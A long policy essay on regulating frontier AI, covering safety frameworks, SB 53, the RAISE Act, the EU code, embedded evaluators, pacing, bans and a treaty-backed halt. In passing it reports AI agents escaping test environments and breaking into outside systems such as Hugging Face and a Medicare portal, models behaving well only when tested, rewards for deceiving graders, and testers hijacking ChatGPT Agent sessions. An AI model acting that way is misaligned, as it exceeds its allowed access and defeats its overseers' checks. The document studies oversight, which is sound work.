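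The word "greatly" would also be hard to apply. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A law that defined "greatly accelerate" as doubling the pace would exclude Anthropic, while a threshold of 1.5 times would include it. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the 80 percent, so the true value could put the company above or below either threshold. Anthropic had also commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. An agency would need the power to see that evidence to enforce such a threshold.

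Vagueness is especially a problem because the bill carries prison sentences. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and ignore it. A developer often cannot be sure what a new model can do until it has finished training. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal provisions that do not make clear what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it rejected part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to assess that risk. Whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence is at least as speculative. The six listed traits would help the bill's defenders in court, but less so if judges treated them only as examples.

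When Casar presented the bill in September, two months before Schlangen's article, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. He and Schlangen could both be right, because a program that looks for tumors in scans has none of the traits they describe, while the most capable general-purpose models probably have several.

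Supporters could also answer that the provision is meant to outlaw some existing models. A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late if people could no longer enforce it, so the law has to stop developers earlier. Governments similarly restrict the materials for a nuclear bomb as well as the bomb itself. But inspectors can measure those materials (uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235), and the bill has no comparable measure for deception or research ability. The early summary by Sanders and Casar would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a milder way to deal with existing models. A drafter could build on that by setting a measurable level for each trait and giving companies time to bring their current models below it.

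In November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower bill, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, that he thought some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, but Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Salvaggio doubts that the term has a clear meaning and asks what the "self" in it refers to. At Anthropic, Claude had written 80 percent of the code that the company adopted by May 2026, but people still directed the work. A definition that covers such work would ban everyday practice at a leading company, while one that covers only work done without people would let a company escape the ban by having one engineer approve each step.

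## Requiring risk assessments and outside inspection

The mildest legal requirements let a covered company keep developing frontier models but make it show how it is handling the danger, for example by publishing its safety policy, reporting incidents or letting inspectors in. Most of these requirements only produce information, but requiring approval before release lets an outsider stop a product.

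### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. For each danger, such as help with biological weapons, the company describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger seriously worse. It then tests its models, and any model that reaches that level needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training build a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter filters and better protection against theft.

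In that case a framework changed what a company did, but the company had set the level, run the tests and judged the results itself. It can also rewrite the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Even if that is correct, the public cannot rely on such a pledge when competition is most intense.

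SB 53 made frameworks compulsory in California on January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer must publish one, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months.

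Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Companies have not always been that prompt; Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping its word. Because a company can be fined for breaking its promises, it has an incentive to make them vague. The law limits this somewhat by listing topics that every framework must address and by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

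New York's RAISE Act, as amended after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. They must decide in advance how much systemic risk they would accept, justify that limit to the European Commission, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable. Each company still proposes its own standard, but a regulator can see the reasoning and challenge it. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Meta is still subject to the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

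| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Publish and follow | Complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a covered model; review yearly |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the Commission, by release, with a short delay in some cases |
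| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; large developers disclose how far they used it | Optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

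Large companies face much higher maximum fines in Europe than in California. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe. California's attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach that amount. Even for a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones. A company might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit or having to hand over internal documents than about the fine.

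### Reporting incidents

An incident report to a regulator describes something that has already gone wrong, so it depends less on a company's predictions than a risk assessment does. Regulators can also compare reports from several companies and notice a shared fault. Beginning in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incident reports each year.

But SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to events that meet the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. A similar breach in California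 might fall outside SB 53's definition, in which case the deadline would never start. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would fit such an event better if the AI Act covered the model.

A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have nothing to report, while one that searches its records carefully looks accident-prone. Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models reaching the internet from test environments and then entering other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That number alone does not show that Anthropic is more careless than a company that disclosed none. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies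 to keep records of what their agents do and punishing failure to report much more heavily than the incident itself.

### Tests by government institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, and look for ways around its safeguards. They can use classified knowledge that a company's own testers lack. They usually test under voluntary agreements, so a company can release a model even if an institute advises against it.

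In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI's tests had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix the weaknesses, since they endangered its customers, and it did so within one business day. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of a voluntary agreement.

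CAISI has since signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a broader agreement with the British institute on the same day.

The White House was then drafting an executive order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). With early access, a power company, for example, could find and fix weaknesses before criminals can use the same model to look for them. Thirty days is longer than some testers have had. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just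 days to evaluate its newest models, down from months for earlier ones.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the order and a national security memorandum that followed four days later as a turn toward caution. He contrasts them with January 2025, when Trump ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI. One of those measures had required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The new order only encourages cooperation, so the government regains some access to models but cannot require it.

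The government also kept the framework for these reviews confidential. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, urged Trump to publish it. A group of advocacy organizations sent him the letter on September 9. Officials have a good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone do it. But the government could publish its procedure, including which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result, without revealing anything dangerous. Outsiders could then judge whether it treated every company alike.

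### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so the accord also applies to models that are not superintelligent.

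Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish what the accord calls four layers of controls and auditing. Mascellino describes them as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
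2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

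The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino's summary mentions no deadline for the four layers, no penalty for companies without them, and no agency to check compliance. According to the summary, the external auditor reports to the board and has no duty to inform the government or the public, so a company could honor this part of the accord without telling either of them anything new.

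Other laws might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. Investors can sue over misleading statements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly because they may be liable for leaving out a serious risk. But a court would struggle to decide whether a company had broken a promise to monitor alignment, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment.

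The accord still covers things that the state laws do not. SB 53 does not require an external auditor or a board committee. The accord's first layer applies during training, when the models that caused the incidents of 2026 were still inside their developers' networks. If all six companies set up the four layers, a legislature could later require them by law at little extra cost, and the companies could hardly call them unworkable. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

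The effectiveness of the inner layers depends on whether executives listen to them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In principle, a board committee should hear such warnings when executives ignore them, but OpenAI's history is discouraging. Its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

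### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An independent audit examines the company as well as its models. An evaluator might ask whether a model can write malicious software, while an auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether the results reached the people who approved the release, and whether the safeguards it described in public exist. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, auditors make a short visit and rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they have enough access to detect deception by the company.

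Embedded evaluators would work inside the company instead of visiting. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders, from an organization such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. The team would check that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the company's training process.

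Access to training matters because a finished model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Someone who could follow the training might notice, before the model was finished, that the developer was accidentally rewarding it for deceiving its graders. An embedded evaluator could also read engineers' messages about a fault, whereas an outside tester usually gets a model, a deadline and whatever documents the company has prepared. Outsiders have also contributed after an incident. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, and Amodei relied on it when he described agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of their group.

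Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, attend meetings with managers, and check samples of loans to see whether the bank rated them correctly. If they find a weakness, they tell the board to correct it, and the agency can follow up with formal orders and fines.

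Embedded AI evaluators have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. A bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to see the bank's records, and obstructing the examination is a crime. An embedded evaluator works for a private organization, sees only what its agreement with the company allows, and can't order the company to change anything. The company can also end the inspection by ending the agreement.

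Bank examiners have failed even with all those powers. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. A confidential 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that examiners often deferred to the banks where they worked and feared contradicting their own superiors. A drafter who copies bank supervision should set deadlines for a company to respond to findings, and should rotate evaluators before they start to think like the company's staff.

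Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with them by November, and that the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That somewhat overstates the accord, because an auditor who visited once a year and never saw a training run would also satisfy its third layer.

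The November essay outlines legislation based on five principles. The first three cover required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, while the other two would limit the speed of development. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported requiring risk assessments for commercially released models, and he links to SB 53 as an example. The principles on auditing and embedded evaluators go beyond that law, which leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. He describes Anthropic's actions so far as first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalize them over time.

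A law requiring AI companies to accept embedded evaluators would remove the evaluators' greatest weakness, which is that a company can end their access when it dislikes their conclusions. If someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators, the law would also partly answer the suspicion that Anthropic recommends rules that suit itself. Legislators would still have to decide who pays the evaluators, whom they must tell about an incident, and what they may publish. Even with excellent access, an evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality agreement might be unable to warn anyone outside the company about a serious danger.

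### How a company can defeat an inspection

An inspector who examines only part of a company's work can still learn a great deal, as long as the inspector picks the part. Suppose that a company carries out many training runs, that 20 of them contain a serious fault, and that an evaluator examines a randomly chosen 10 percent. If the evaluator recognizes the fault on sight, the chance of finding at least one case is

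1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

If the evaluator recognizes the fault only half the time, the chance of finding it is still 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. But if the company picks the runs, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving out the 20 that show the fault. A right to choose freely from a complete list of runs is therefore more useful than a large selection prepared by the company. Someone also has to check that the list is complete, perhaps by comparing it with records of how much computing power the company used.

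Companies also influence what the public learns afterward. Anthropic redacted METR's November 2026 report on the speed of the company's progress, so readers cannot check the report's conclusion against METR's best evidence, even if Anthropic had a sincere reason for the cuts. SB 53 partly solves this problem for the documents it requires. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

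Evaluators who need a company's permission to test its models have reason to soften their criticism. An organization that publishes a harsh report may lose early access to the next model, which it needs for much of its work. The problem is worse when the company also pays the evaluator. American auditors had a similar conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most such services to companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect the auditors, and AI evaluation has no comparable board yet.

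An inspector also needs employees who will talk. Staff know about skipped tests and ignored warnings that an outsider could miss after weeks of reading documents. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

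The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has a legitimate reason to protect. Either way, OpenAI employees who have to speak to an evaluator now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, concerned such conversations, and they may decide to say as little as possible.

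SB 53 might not have protected them even if their account is entirely correct. It prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter. A private evaluator is not on that list. The protection also covers only employees, so an embedded evaluator who works for somebody else would have to rely on other laws or a contract. A drafter could add approved evaluators to the list. The law should also state beforehand what employees may share with evaluators, because otherwise the company can decide afterward that they shared too much.

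### Approval before release

The strongest measure of this kind would prohibit a company from releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved it. The company would bear the burden of proof, so unclear evidence would keep the model off the market. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show that a company broke the law, and the model stays on the market if the evidence is unclear. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

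No American law requires such approval for frontier models. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that clause. Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI risk evaluation comes closer. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, but it does not make release depend on passing the evaluation. In Europe, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

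China already has a form of approval. Companies there must register public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and officials check how the models answer sensitive questions. These checks have focused on whether answers are politically acceptable, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking. A regulator's approval is also little evidence about the risk of losing control of a model unless the regulator tests for that risk.

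Approval also needs an agency with enough skilled staff to understand the models, or it may end up relying on the companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new type of airliner, but it delegated much of that work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that some of the employees doing this work had known about problems and not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent of respondents had felt potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

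Opponents also object that regulation would delay releases. Certifying an airliner takes years, while leading AI companies release new models every few months. A slow regulator would keep useful products from the public, including tools for finding and repairing security weaknesses, and the wait would be harder on small companies than on large ones. A regulator could shorten the delay by approving minor updates automatically and by starting its review during training, when embedded evaluators could already be collecting evidence.

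A regulator that required approval only for release would act too late to prevent some of the danger, even if it were fast and competent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any decision about selling the system to customers. Preventing a similar break-in would require a company to get approval before it let a new model run as an agent on computers connected to the internet.

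## Slowing or banning the most advanced development

A company that passes every inspection can still develop more capable models as fast as it likes. Some people doubt that any inspection will be good enough if capabilities keep growing at the current rate, so they want to limit development itself.

A pause is temporary, so anyone proposing one has to say what would end it, while a ban lasts until a legislature repeals it. Pacing would slow development without halting it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has defined how pacing would work, so opponents attack its supporters over policies those supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it may not bring. He describes pacing as choosing a speed for development, slower when further progress would overwhelm institutions and faster when security and society's defenses are good enough.

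Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for slowing the most advanced AI development. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar combines a pause with a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, wants a treaty to halt such development worldwide.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who decides | What ends it | What the time is for |
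|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (Sanders and Casar) | Development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Congress, then a new federal department | The department is staffed and has set rules | Writing rules and setting up reviews |
| Pacing (Amodei) | For 60 to 90 days, use of a much more capable model to improve later ones; also models whose safety has not kept up | A government agency | The waiting period runs out, or safety catches up | Alignment and security work, outside checks, public debate |
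| Ban (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it | Congress | Repeal | None; the aim is prevention |
| Treaty-backed halt (MIRI) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Member countries, led by the United States and China | Countries can develop superintelligence safely | Learning how to do so |

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that nobody could have used the time well, since models could not yet act coherently as agents, seriously deceive people or hack. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators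 would confirm that they had.

Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers can learn more from today's models. But the 2023 letter also called for companies to agree on shared safety protocols and help policymakers build new institutions, and neither task required better models. Amodei now says that pacing development would give society more time to deliberate, but that argument was equally good in 2023.

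Amodei's November essay is more specific. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main proposal, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, while still allowing everyday uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters training data. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

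A separate principle would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could apply this to models a company used only internally, including the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic has started with much smaller steps. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, though it may use the model immediately for safety and security work. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

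Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, has estimated the delay such measures would cause by simulating the growth of AI research ability with and without them. If, from January 2027, every incremental improvement triggered a 60-to-90-day wait, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

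These are medians from a very uncertain model, but small delays make sense because a company can continue its research during a waiting period with people and the previous model, losing only the extra speed the new model would have provided. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements if none of them counted as "significantly greater" capability.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day promise absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He had first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer, and he believes the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a decisive level of capability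 once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 84 days.

Lifland supports a longer waiting period but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An agency can measure computing power, while a decision to block a particular model depends on a risk assessment that experts will dispute. A cap would also slow research between major new models, when no waiting period would apply. But it would slow safety research too, unless the agency could distinguish it from other AI research.

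### The Sanders-Casar bill and its relatives

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Besides the permanent ban, the bill he and Casar introduced includes an immediate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

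Chartered companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. Requiring plans would let officials learn about a dangerous project before the system existed, unlike rules that apply only at release. A person who violated the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

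The pause would end once the department is ready, even if AI has not been shown to be safe. A president who opposed the pause could end it early by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, while senators who supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau did not open for a year, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. At the current speed of AI development, a three-year pause would be a very different policy from a six-month one. A drafter could prevent these problems by setting a maximum length or naming the rules the department must issue before the pause can end.

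The pause would also let companies keep improving smaller models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then within about a year a company that stayed just under 10^25 operations could match a model that had used nearly three times as much. A long pause would therefore need a threshold that falls over time or some limit on research.

Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed stopping the construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes a law to protect people from harmful AI. His *AI Data Center Moratorium* quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Inspectors can easily see whether a data center is under construction, but companies could still use the chips they already have to train more capable models.

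The AI Kill Switch Act, a milder bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to do this, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would leave most development alone, but an order would work only if officials recognized the danger in time and the model was still on computers that the company controlled.

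British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban could affect one of the leading developers directly. But Google could move the work to another country, so Britain could not prevent superintelligence by itself. A ban there would do more good as an example to other governments or as a first step toward a treaty.

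### A halt under a treaty

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a national ban is not enough, because a superintelligence built in any country would kill people in every country. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and let people keep using existing AI applications.

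That limit is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold and would prohibit a new training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this rule, better training methods would eventually let someone build a dangerous system below the limit. But the rule would restrict what scientists may study and publish, which many people would find harder to accept than a limit on data centers. The drafters wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

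Lifland is closer to MIRI than to Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China appeared determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

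The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small will take many years of slowdown. Neither can prove his estimate, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for doing so, which gives Lifland some support, although researchers might make faster progress with the help of better AI.

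### Measuring how fast AI is improving

Limiting the speed of AI development requires knowing how fast AI is improving. OpenAI has called for shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, ABC News reports. Even a fixed waiting period requires some measure, because an agency has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. Companies and evaluators have published at least three kinds of measures, and their results differ widely.

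One measure is the share of research that AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This share is useful for judging how close a company is to full recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't measure how quickly the work gets done.

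Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If AI leads 26 percent of the work (s = 0.26), the factor is 1.35. However, METR's figures for Anthropic, published in November, imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI would have to lead at least 41 percent of the work to produce that speed-up through AI-led work alone. Both estimates can be right if AI also speeds up work that people lead, or if its share had grown by November. But a law that limited the AI-led share to 26 percent would not limit progress to 1.35 times its old speed.

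Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Perplexity and Intelligence" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models over time on the company's own code. "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (METR, November 2026) uses these data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between compute and loss would suggest a slower decline, because each further reduction requires a larger increase in compute.

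Loss is a precise number that a company can compute before giving a model tools or letting it act as an agent. But results from two companies are comparable only if both use the same text, and outsiders cannot repeat a test on OpenAI's private code. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without changing the base model's loss.

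Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people worry about. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 is based on well-specified tasks, according to Reason. Results on such tasks may exaggerate progress on open-ended research. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve, because scores can hardly rise once models answer nearly every question correctly.

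The sevenfold and twofold accelerations don't contradict each other, because they come from different companies, compare different periods and measure different abilities. A given fall in loss also need not produce the same gain in useful ability every time. But the choice of measure would matter a great deal in a law. If a speed limit allowed progress at three times its earlier rate, OpenAI would exceed the limit when measured by its pretraining loss, while Anthropic would be under it when measured by its benchmark results.

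Companies would also adapt to whichever measure the law used. If the law limited loss, for example, a company could put more effort into later training. An agency could make this harder by using several measures, keeping some of its tests secret, and having embedded evaluators check how the company arrived at its numbers.

### How long a lead lasts

A company or country that slows down alone will eventually lose its lead. Suppose that the leader is L months ahead, meaning that its rival would need L months to reach the leader's present position. The leader then slows to a fraction f of the rival's pace. After t months, the rival has made t months of progress and the leader f × t, so the remaining lead is

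L − (1 − f) × t

The lead reaches zero after

L / (1 − f) months

If the leader works at three-quarters of its rival's pace, a six-month lead lasts 24 months and a three-month lead lasts 12.

| Leader's pace compared with its rival's | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
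| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0% (a complete halt) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

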